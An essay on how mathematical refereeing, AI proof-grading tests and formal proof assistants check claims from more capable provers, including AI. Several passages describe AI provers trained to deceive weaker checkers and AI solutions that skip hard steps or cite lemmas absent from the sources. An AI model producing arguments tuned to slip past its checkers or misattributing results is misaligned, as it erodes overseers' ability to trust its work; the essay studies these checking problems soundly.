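# Human institutions of proof checking as models for checkable AI

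## The problem of checking a more capable party

Most people who rely on a mathematical proof, a company's accounts or the result of an experiment could not have produced it themselves, and few could examine all of it. An investor reads a balance sheet without having counted the stock in the warehouse. A number theorist uses a theorem from another field whose proof would take a year to learn. Mathematics, accounting and experimental science each have institutions that check such work. Journals send proofs to referees, outside auditors examine companies' books, and laboratories repeat one another's experiments. Mathematicians also use proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a fixed logical language.

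AI systems now put their users in the same position. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts how the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 and released the proof only as Lean code, with no accompanying paper. Human institutions have long judged claims from people who know more than the judges do, and the institutions' failures are on record. They are therefore an obvious place to look for methods, though some of these methods may work only when the prover is human.

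### Provers, checkers and their two errors

A *prover* is the person or AI system that makes a claim and gives an argument for it. A *checker* is the person, institution or program that decides whether to accept the claim (AI researchers usually write "verifier"). The prover may be right, mistaken or lying, and the checker normally cannot look inside the prover to find out which.

A *false acceptance* occurs when a checker accepts a wrong claim, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects a correct one. Papers on AI checking often use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but not consistently. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for a valid solution that the checker rejects, while *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a flawed proof that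 the checker accepts.

A checker can easily avoid accepting flawed proofs if it doesn't matter how many correct ones it rejects, and vice versa. A checker that rejects everything never accepts a flawed proof, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 came close to this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), reporting errors in all 247 correct proofs it saw. In the same test, DeepSeek-Reasoner had the worst record on flawed proofs, passing 28 of 53. Even a more careful system can fault the correct work of honest provers. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks a person's prose proof by translating it into Lean. The tool rarely accepted a bad proof, but it also faulted more than a quarter of the 56 fully correct proofs, marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

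### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1874 the English economist William Stanley Jevons asked readers which two numbers multiply together to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know. The answer is 89,681 × 96,079. Finding the smaller factor by hand, by trying one prime after another as a divisor, takes more than 8,000 divisions, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. Jevons's prediction was wrong, since MathWorld's *Jevons' Number* lists a factorization published in 1903 and a modern computer needs only milliseconds. His wider observation that an operation can be easy while its inverse is hard, which the University of Maryland lecture *Jevons' Number* credits to him, has held up better.

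A checker can verify a claimed factorization by multiplying the factors, no matter who supplied them. A dishonest prover gains nothing from being cleverer than the checker, because no wrong pair of factors gives the right product.

Other checks rely on chance. Suppose a prover claims that a table of numbers C is the product of two tables A and B, each with 100 rows and 100 columns. Multiplying A by B with the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which takes at most 30,000 multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes this method, called Freivalds' check, among its examples. The paper considers a person with limited time who questions a language model that may be far more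 capable. In a simpler example, a conference schedule must meet J requirements, and the organizer tests one at random. A schedule with a conflict fails the test with probability at least 1/J, whatever arguments the model has offered for it.

Repeating a check makes false acceptances less likely, but it also makes false rejections more likely, because people make mistakes and a single failed check means rejection in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues. Suppose a person using Freivalds' check makes a mistake on one check in fifty, and each mistake leads them to reject a correct table. After five checks, a wrong table passes at most one time in 32, or about 3%, and a correct one passes about 90% of the time. After ten checks, the figures are roughly 0.1% and 82%. These figures rest on the generous assumption that a mistake never hides a real error. The protocol descends from the theory of interactive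 proofs, in which *soundness* is the guarantee that false claims rarely pass and *completeness* is the guarantee that true claims from an honest prover usually do. Zhang and colleagues set a limit on each type of error and ask how many checks, if any, would meet both limits.

### Why prose is different

A proof written for human readers can't be checked with one calculation, the way a factorization can be checked by multiplying the factors. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), its correctness "lies in whether every step follows from the ones before it", so one false step can invalidate a forty-page proof even if the rest is sound. Naik and colleagues point out that prose proofs also contain ambiguities, unstated assumptions and leaps, and a reader has to decide whether each leap is routine or skips the hard part of the proof.

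*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, reports a test in which four AI systems attempted ten research problems whose human authors had not yet made their solutions public. The referees kept finding that the AI solutions spelled out routine parts in great detail and hurried over the hardest steps, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. One solution to a probability problem relied on two lemmas that it attributed to the literature. Neither seems to appear in the sources it cited, and the referees built a counterexample to one of them. It took specialists to catch this. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten solutions for $117, whereas grading those and 29 others involved thirty expert referees and a two-day meeting at Harvard, so checking the solutions probably cost more money than producing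 them.

AI systems could also do the checking. Naik and colleagues gave six models proofs of competition problems that human experts had already graded. They scored each model by averaging the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so blind guessing would earn 50%. The scores ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%, though stronger models have come out since. Sometimes a model repeated the flawed step and approved it. Sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and passed the proof as if it were complete. Stricter instructions brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but also made them reject more correct proofs. The low false-acceptance rate alone does not show whether the models were finding the errors or just rejecting most proofs.

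Breaking the argument into small pieces helps less than one might hope. The prover then writes out the whole argument and the checker only has to confirm single steps. *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats this division of labor as the reason such a review is feasible. But Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Many proposals for supervising advanced AI start from the hypothesis that judging work is easier than producing it. This hypothesis fits factoring numbers well, but whether it holds for prose is an empirical question, and the answer seems to change with the field, the reader and the prover's habits.

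One response is to train the prover for checkable output, rewarding it both for right answers and for arguments that let a weaker checker reach the right verdict. In the best-known early attempt, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, sometimes to help and sometimes to deceive, while a much smaller model learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful ones more accurately. By contrast, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model optimized only for right answers as on less optimized ones. The method needed problems with known answers, and it lowered accuracy. *Mitigating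 Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 60% against 80%. It avoids the loss by having a second model rewrite a finished solution in checkable form, but does not test the result on people.

### What an acceptance is worth

Knowing how often a checker errs does not yet tell a reader how far to trust a claim that has passed. That also depends on what people and machines submit. Let p be the share of submitted claims that are true, a the rate at which the checker accepts true claims, and f the rate at which it accepts false ones. The chance P that an accepted claim is true is then

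P = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The top line counts the true claims that get through, and the bottom line counts everything that gets through.

If a checker with a = 0.95 and f = 0.2 receives 2,000 claims and half are true, it accepts 950 of the 1,000 true claims and 200 of the 1,000 false ones, so 950 of the 1,150 accepted claims are true, or 83%. If only one claim in twenty is true, the checker, with the same a and f, accepts 95 of the 100 true claims and 380 of the 1,900 false ones, and P falls to 95 out of 475, or 20%. A reader who had learned from experience to trust the claims it accepts would now be wrong about four out of five of them.

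When true claims are rare, the share of accepted claims that are true depends almost entirely on f, the rate at which the checker accepts false claims. Accepting every true claim (a = 1) would raise the second figure only from 20% to 21%. To get back to 83% while one claim in twenty is true, the checker has to cut f from 20% to about 1%, and to reach 95% it has to cut f to about 0.25%.

The calculation is an old one from medical testing, where a positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied it to science and concluded that for most study designs and settings, a research claim is more likely to be false than true. The article was hugely influential, but *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* recounts that critics thought its assumptions too pessimistic. Goodman and Greenland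 (2007), in a reply under the same main title, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found a degree of circularity in the argument, because the model gave even good studies so little weight that its conclusion was partly built in. Nobody disputes the formula, which is plain probability, but p, a and f are hard to measure, and a writer who picks them freely can get almost any answer.

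There is reason to expect a low p for AI provers on the hardest questions. Nie and colleagues assume that valid solutions are rare among the candidates AI systems generate for open scientific problems, and that experts can't read every candidate. They therefore tune their checking system to reject as many invalid solutions as it can while keeping false rejections under a fixed limit, which in the formula means keeping a high and lowering f. Famous problems had a low p long before AI. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, as Maier notes, and almost all are wrong.

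The rate f is an average over the false claims that happen to arrive, so a value measured on honest mistakes may be far too low for a prover that has learned which errors a checker misses. Zhang and colleagues ask for something stronger, a limit that holds for every false claim and every strategy the prover might use. Freivalds' check has that property, but nobody has shown that a referee reading forty pages of prose does.

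### Five questions to ask of an institution

Referees, auditors and replicators differ so much that it helps to compare them on the same five points: how much of the argument the checker examines, who the checker is, what standard a claim must meet, who pays for the checking, and what happens when someone finds an error. The first three mostly affect a and f. Payment matters because a checker who depends on the prover for income has a reason to be lenient. The consequences of an error can change p, since people who expect to suffer for a false claim will submit fewer of them.

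The June 2026 test of AI provers is a convenient example because Abouzaid and colleagues documented the whole procedure. Referees examined 39 complete written solutions, giving most weight to correctness and some to novelty, exposition and citations. Two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They chose among four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. A gap was minor if the referee was so confident a competent mathematician could repair it that they saw no need to check the repair.

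Some of the funding came from Anthropic and OpenAI, companies whose products might be tested. Both made unrestricted donations, and OpenAI's model was one of the four systems tested. The organizers used the donations to create the problems and assess the solutions, including modest research funding for the referees. None of the donations went to paying the editorial board.

The organizers' only response to errors was to publish the referee reports and the reasons for each verdict. One solution to a geometry problem followed a published paper line by line in places, down to its terminology and the letters it used as labels, without citing it. Both referees objected. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author immediately. However, their rules set minor revisions as the lowest mark for a correct and comprehensible proof, so the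 solution received that mark.

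## What referees of mathematics journals check

The organizers of the June test modeled their grading on mathematics journals, where an editor asks an outside expert, the referee, to judge a submitted paper. Few people have studied what referees do with a proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reports the largest study so far, based on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and on more than 100 referee reports and letters. Most of the editors worked for highly ranked journals, so their accounts may make refereeing look better than it is at an average journal.

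### From submission to acceptance

In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2024), Greiffenhagen uses the same interviews to follow a paper through a journal. The editor first rejects papers that are plainly unsuitable. One editor rejects 70% or 80% of submissions at this point, another only about 5%. At leading journals, the editor then asks one or more senior mathematicians for a *quick opinion* on whether the results would be important enough to publish if the proofs were correct. This practice spread in the early 2000s as submissions grew. The expert reads the introduction, skims the rest and often suggests someone who could check the details. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. Most rejected papers are turned down because they aren't interesting enough, not because someone has found a mistake.

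A paper that passes the initial screening goes to a technical referee, who checks the proofs. There is usually only one, often a younger mathematician, because editors find senior ones too busy to read closely. The referee knows who wrote the paper, but the author does not learn who the referee is. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said refereeing usually takes eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other fields, though one had done nothing else for about six weeks. Referees are volunteers and get little credit for the work, as the mathematician Terence Tao notes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). Editors are reluctant to ask a second person to check the same proof.

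The report is typically one to five pages long. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, describe it as a short recommendation followed by a long list of corrections. Some referees in Greiffenhagen's collection certify that everything is correct, while others admit that they did not check every detail but are comfortable with the overall structure. The author revises and the referee reads again, sometimes for two or three rounds. An editor who receives a thin report can ask for another, but by then the journal may have held the paper for months. One editor admitted to publishing the paper "grudgingly" most of the time.

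The technical check matters more at some journals than at others. At one group of journals, editors put the chance of acceptance after a favorable quick opinion at 80% to 90%. At another group it is below half, because the technical referee also judges importance. These figures are editors' impressions, since Greiffenhagen could not obtain statistics.

### How a referee reads a proof

Editors disagree about how much of a proof the referee should check. In March 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Six editors wanted referees to check all proofs in detail, though one of them added that they were happy to find a referee who checked some. Five wanted referees to check some proofs, and two did not choose an answer. The sample is too small to show how common each view is. Estimates of the time needed to check a paper's correctness ranged from 5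 to 80 hours. Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 54 mathematicians about their own refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen, the mathematicians also differed over whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors.

Many of Greiffenhagen's interviewees began by saying that they do not read line by line. Referees look for the outline of the argument and separate the steps that familiar techniques could handle from those they would not know how to do. They may never check the familiar steps. Referees who have worked on the problem already know where earlier attempts failed. One such interviewee opens a 70-page paper at page 37, because the hard part has to be there.

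Referees also compare the paper with what they already know. A referee may check every word of a passage if a theorem looks too strong, the method looks too weak to prove it, a small lemma doesn't fit with other papers in the area, or the level of detail suddenly drops. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found much the same habits. In Greiffenhagen's summary, they typically checked in detail only results that looked surprising or suspicious.

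Referees also consider the author's record. They read established specialists less closely, unless the specialist has moved into a new area, and they are warier of recent PhDs and people known for sloppy papers. Editors defend this as a sensible use of scarce time, since the author knows the paper best and has a reputation to lose. In terms of the formula for accepted claims, the referee guesses p from the author's name and adjusts the effort to match. This practice is weakest at catching mistakes in routine-looking steps by authors with good records. One interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, thought it excellent, and "simply believed" the second.

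### Gaps and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Referees seldom find an outright error. Much more often they get stuck at a step that the author treats as obvious, and they report a gap. Gaps are normal, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to read. The referee often can't tell whether a gap is harmless, serious or just their own failure to follow, so they ask the author. Usually the author supplies a few more lines, but sometimes the author has no answer and withdraws the paper. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One interviewee and a colleague had spent several weeks on a paper that they did not believe, without finding a mistake.

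The best-known case is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993. Two referees, one of them Nick Katz, spent a whole summer on it and emailed Wiles questions every day. Greiffenhagen, following Simon Singh's history of the theorem, recounts that Wiles answered them easily until one question exposed a fundamental flaw, a step he could not justify. Katz had missed the problem earlier, when he attended a lecture course in which Wiles presented the argument. Wiles repaired the proof in September 1994 with Richard Taylor's help, and it was published in 1995.

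Katz caught the flaw when he could stop at any step and ask for a justification, which is hard to do in a lecture. But two experts spent a summer on this result, which the whole field cared about, whereas one person spends a day or two on an ordinary paper. The method also relied on Wiles admitting that he had no answer.

### Whether two experts would agree

A second referee would add little if experts nearly always reached the same verdict on a proof. Journals with one referee per paper provide no data on agreement, so Geist and colleagues studied conferences, where several referees judge each submission. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two referees agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 at the one purely mathematical conference in their data, which had 76 papers. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer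 science, where the main results are also theorems. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences was 0.13.

Referees judge whether to accept a paper, so their verdicts mix correctness with novelty and interest. Conference referees may also say that they did not check the details. Two referees who both skip a flawed lemma and recommend acceptance count as agreeing.

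In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. The argument was elementary, so the disagreement probably came from different standards for what a proof may leave out or take for granted, and research papers leave out far more.

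### How many errors reach print

None of these studies measured f, the rate at which referees accept false claims. The most quoted figure comes from Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. That is an anecdote, and "flawed" could include slips that any reader would fix. In 1935 Lecat published a list of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. The list proves that errors reach print, but it gives no rate because nobody counted the sound papers.

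Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that serious errors were rare and that most came to light when someone tried to use the result. Authors often find the errors themselves. While correcting the printer's proofs, one interviewee discovered a fatal mistake that the referee had missed, and withdrew the paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely, so the known errors are an undercount of unknown size.

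"Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed," the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in an opinion piece that Geist and colleagues quote. He said that the supposed referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems in order. Geist and colleagues' survey of editors partly supports him. On average, the editors thought that only 52% of referees checked correctness well, with estimates of 61% at top journals and 43% at middle-ranking ones. Some of Greiffenhagen's editors described refereeing at minor journals as almost nonexistent, though one thought that less sought-after referees might be more thorough because they have more time.

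Andersen accepts that most papers have a single referee who does not check every line, but argues that, given how mathematicians work, one referee is enough to judge whether a proof is valid. The interviews give this some support. Referees concentrate on the places where proofs in their field tend to fail, and the author has normally checked the rest. A second referee with the same training may not help much. If one referee misses a serious flaw half the time, two who err independently would both miss it a quarter of the time, but two who skip the same routine-looking lemma would both miss it nearly half the time.

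Nathanson and Andersen disagree more about whether refereeing is good enough than about what referees do. Relying on one referee who checks only some steps is reasonable if the author has made an honest effort to check the rest. Otherwise, much of the proof may be unchecked.

### Refereeing proofs by AI

First Proof, the project behind the June test, has run three batches of problems. In the first, in February 2026, mathematicians posted ten research problems, gave anyone a week to try them and kept their own solutions encrypted. *First Proof* (2026) presents this as a preliminary effort, and the organizers did not grade the answers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some of the AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the second batch, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees.

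Abouzaid and colleagues rated 5 of the 39 solutions in that batch essentially flawless, 12 in need of minor revisions and 3 in need of major revisions, and rejected the other 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. The referees' task was easier than a journal referee's in one respect, because they could compare each solution with a human proof of at most eight pages that another expert had already checked. But the grading was blind, so they couldn't consider an author's record.

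The referees caught some errors that a hurried reader could easily have missed. One solution in metric geometry cited an earlier paper by the problem's own author for a theorem that was essentially the statement it was supposed to prove. The paper contained no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. Another solution, to a problem about a randomly perturbed equation, cited a published result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only *almost* everywhere, with possible exceptions on a negligible set. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

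One solution was harder to decide on because it relied on a supposedly known claim that was not in the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors eventually rejected the solution. One referee judged another solution essentially flawless on a technical level but found its arguments so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

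The scoring changed in the third batch, whose results were published on October 14, 2026. About thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A blank answer scored zero, but an incorrect solution could now score below zero, so a system could lose points by guessing. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this made the burden of reading wrong proofs part of the test. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

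A system passed a problem if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several companies' models, passed nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used alone, passed seven. MerLean passed four and Siege passed three. Humanize, which uses the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, passed none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling these results with those from June, because the problems and the scoring had changed.

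The writing was weaker than the mathematics. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, and that the referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. But better writing might not make a referee's job easier. Tao argues that human authors leave traces of the parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI proof can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

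## The argument that proofs are accepted by a social process

A referee is only one of the people who may read a proof. Colleagues usually hear about it before the author submits it to a journal, and after publication other mathematicians may teach it, shorten it or build on it. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that confidence in a theorem comes from this longer process, and that a proof checked by machine could never earn the same confidence. The paper opposed program verification, the attempt to prove with formal logic that a program does what its specification says. Its argument now matters for mathematics too, because AI systems produce formal proofs that no person has read.

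### The argument of 1979

De Millo and colleagues start from the premise that published proofs are not formal derivations. A formal derivation proceeds from axioms by fixed rules, in steps small enough to check mechanically. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead showed in *Principia Mathematica* that ordinary proofs can be rewritten this way, but after three enormous volumes they had not got past the elementary facts of arithmetic. One estimate put a formal proof of a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan at about two thousand pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Mathematicians don't write formal derivations, and they find one another's mistakes without them.

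The next premise is that belief in a theorem grows as people work with it. A mathematician with a new proof tells a colleague, and writes it up if the colleague finds it believable. Readers who accept the published version restate it in their own terms, and the different versions come to support one another. By 1979 there were more than fifty proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers that Gauss alone had proved at least half a dozen times. People also generalize the theorem and use it in other proofs, and they trust it more if no contradiction follows. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, from the early 1960s, was so strange that hardly anyone understood it at first. Other logicians then reinterpreted it in algebraic terms and connected it with familiar ideas, and graduate students in set theory now learn it routinely. Most theorems never receive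 this attention. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that 200,000 were published every year, and only a tiny fraction come to be understood and believed by any sizable group.

De Millo and colleagues argue that machine verifications are too long and dull for anyone to treat them like this. They imagine a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of verification and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody would sketch those lines on a napkin for a friend, or borrow from them, because changing one line of a program can upset everything proved about it. So no community of readers would form, and people would have to believe a verification "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

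The three authors also predicted that verifying any system large and flexible enough for real work would be impossible, and that the word "VERIFIED" would never appear for such a system. This prediction could turn out wrong even if they were right about where trust comes from, so the two claims need separate tests.

### How scrutiny changed Euler's formula

De Millo and colleagues cite *Proofs and Refutations*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, for an example of a theorem that changed under scrutiny. Lakatos traced the history of Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

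DeMillo and Lipton returned to the example in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which explains that Euler assumed a solid was in one piece, with no holes through it and no hollows inside. Mathematicians later thought of solids that broke the formula. A square picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

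Some mathematicians tightened the definition of a polyhedron until it excluded the awkward cases, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others looked for the step in the proof that failed for the picture frame and turned its hidden assumption into a condition of the theorem. Euler's formula took almost two hundred years to reach a stable form. That version was more informative, because V − E + F is 2 for a solid whose surface could be stretched into a sphere and 0 for one shaped like a ring.

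A proof assistant would have exposed the hidden assumption by requiring Euler to define a polyhedron before it accepted anything. But it could not have determined which definition was worth using. If he had chosen solids without holes or dents, the program would have accepted his theorem, and its output would have given no hint of the picture frame.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, warn that if mathematicians used a checker only to throw out wrong proofs, they would lose the refutations from which new concepts grow. They also note that Lakatos was concerned mainly with definitions and descriptive concepts. He thought the set of basic logical terms had become stable by the 1930s. His history is therefore good evidence that people have to argue over definitions, but much weaker evidence that they have to check the logical steps.

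### What a published proof stands for

The 1979 argument is right that journals print informal proofs, but there is another explanation of why readers accept them. In 2004 the philosopher Jody Azzouni proposed the *derivation-indicator view*, that an informal proof convinces competent readers because it indicates that a formal derivation exists. They can see how they would fill in the missing steps, though nobody ever does. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes a family of such views as the dominant position. Critics including Yehuda Rav and Fenner Tanswell reply that a derivation leaves out the meanings and methods that readers take from a proof.

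De Millo and colleagues were closer to this view than their title suggests. They wrote that once mathematicians accept a theorem, they think of it as something that formal logic could demonstrate. The disagreement is over whether this unwritten derivation helps persuade people at all. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a 1979 letter to the journal that he did not believe that a theorem's correctness "is to be decided by a general election". The two positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. Whether a theorem follows from the axioms does not depend on anyone's opinion, but people still need to find out, and for most of history they could do so only by asking other people.

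The derivation-indicator view has its own difficulty, because one theorem has many derivations. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a faulty argument that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, multiply together all the numbers up to N, and add one. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the result is supposedly prime. But for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and Lean can check a correct proof of it. A formal proof of a theorem therefore doesn't show that the argument people learned from the journal was sound. To show that, someone has to formalize that particular argument and check that the formal version follows its steps.

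Later work has weakened the claim that formal proofs were impractical. Asperti and colleagues report that by 2009 there were formal proofs of the prime number theorem, the four-color theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, each between 30,000 and 75,000 lines long. A formal proof, like an informal one, can cite lemmas that have already been checked, in this case by the program, so it doesn't need to expand every step down to the axioms. The alarming page counts of the 1970s were based on expanding every step. The work was still slow, and the mathematician Thomas Hales estimated that it took a week to formalize each printed page of a textbook.

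AI has changed how much human labor a formal proof requires. In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, notes that this was the last of 100 theorems on a well-known list of formalization challenges. Wiles's published proof ran to some 129 pages and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026). *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the formal version took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. Much of that length comes from earlier results that Wiles could cite. In 1979 it was reasonable to say that almost no theorem would ever have a formal derivation, largely because of the human labor involved, but that labor no longer sets the limit.

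### Trusting a proof that nobody reads

The premise that verifications go unread has held up well, since nobody will read 13 million lines. An extreme case is *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026), in which the mathematicians Bhargav Bhatt and János Kollár released 4.5 million lines of Lean from someone who wished to remain anonymous. The code, posted in December 2026, is for a proof of resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic, a result about replacing shapes that have sharp points or creases with smooth ones. It took several days to compile on their computer. A language model wrote explanations of some of the results, but Bhatt and Kollár had only skimmed these explanations and did not guarantee them.

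This proof had no author's reputation to support it, and no seminar or referee had examined it. On the 1979 account, believing it would be blind faith. But its successful compilation is evidence, provided the formal statement matches its label and Lean has not accepted an invalid step.

W. D. Maurer had already explained why in 1979, in one of the first replies to the paper. Asperti and colleagues quote his comparison with compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions for a machine. Programmers trust a compiler's output without reading it because they trust the compiler. De Millo and colleagues wanted people to read, doubt and reuse every verification, but people can do this with the checking program instead. Everyone uses the same checker, so examining it helps to check every proof that it passes.

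The prediction that no community would form has also failed. It rested on the idea that verifications have no necessary connection with one another. Lean's users write proofs on top of a shared library of definitions and lemmas, and a badly chosen definition tends to cause trouble for the next person who needs it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world, many of whom have never met, fill in the holes. They can accept each other's contributions because Lean has checked them.

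Asperti and colleagues base their general reply on this kind of cooperation. They accept that mathematics is a social activity, but deny that formal checking is opposed to it. A traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A proof assistant can take over the certifying and leave people to look for the explanation. This counters the claim that formal proofs can't earn trust, but they concede that such proofs may teach their readers very little.

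### Verified software and physical machines

The forecast about software failed within thirty years. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to write CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification. Their proof took roughly 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C, a lower ratio than in the hypothetical example from 1979.

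Independent tests suggest that verifying CompCert made it more reliable. The developers of Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated programs, found bugs in every compiler they tried. A reader's comment on *A Polemical Overreach?* (Lipton, 2019) quotes their result for CompCert. After about six CPU-years of testing, the version then under development was the only compiler in which they could not find an error that produced wrong code. It had none of the middle-stage errors they had found in all the other compilers, and the middle stages were the part that Leroy's team had verified.

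De Millo and colleagues' narrower forecast, that verification would not play the role in software that proofs play in mathematics, has held up better. Forty years later, the computer scientist Harry Lewis told Lipton that formal verification of large software systems was "still a rarity", although hardware designers used it widely. Verifying a large system can be possible but too expensive, and most programs change too often for anyone to prove them correct by hand.

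*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) summarizes an objection that the philosopher James Fetzer made in 1988. Lowering the cost of proofs could not remove this objection. A formal proof establishes relations between formal objects, such as the text of a program and its specification. It can't establish that a physical machine behaves as formally described, because that is a fact about the world. A proof may show that a program never divides by zero, but a faulty memory chip could still change a number while the program runs.

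Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee a machine's behavior, though an engineer's calculation cannot guarantee a bridge's either. His objection is a reason to keep testing verified software and to keep safeguards in place. Some early enthusiasts had planned to do without them. De Millo and colleagues quote the designers of the programming language Euclid, who made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

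Fetzer's objection is weaker in mathematics because a theorem, unlike a program, doesn't have to control a machine. Faulty hardware could make a proof checker accept a bad proof, but repeating the check on another computer makes that very unlikely. Kallel and El Louadi argue that a different part of Fetzer's reasoning does apply to mathematics. Someone who wants a program to check that a formal statement matches an informal question must first write the question formally, and then has to ask whether that second formal version matches the original. At some point a person has to judge whether the symbols mean what mathematicians meant.

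### Errors that readers missed

If trust in mathematics comes from community scrutiny, it matters how well that scrutiny finds errors. At its best it is quick, as in Lipton's example of Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Several people understood the proof within days, and within a week Viazovska and four others had adapted it to twenty-four dimensions. Lipton wrote that her proof did not need correctness checks, but mathematicians have since checked it in Lean, in a project that began in 2024. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that an AI system called Gauss helped finish the eight-dimensional case in five days.

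Other errors lasted for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kempe's method swapped two colors along a chain of connected regions, and one case needed two such swaps. Mathematicians accepted the argument until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which the two swaps interfered with each other.

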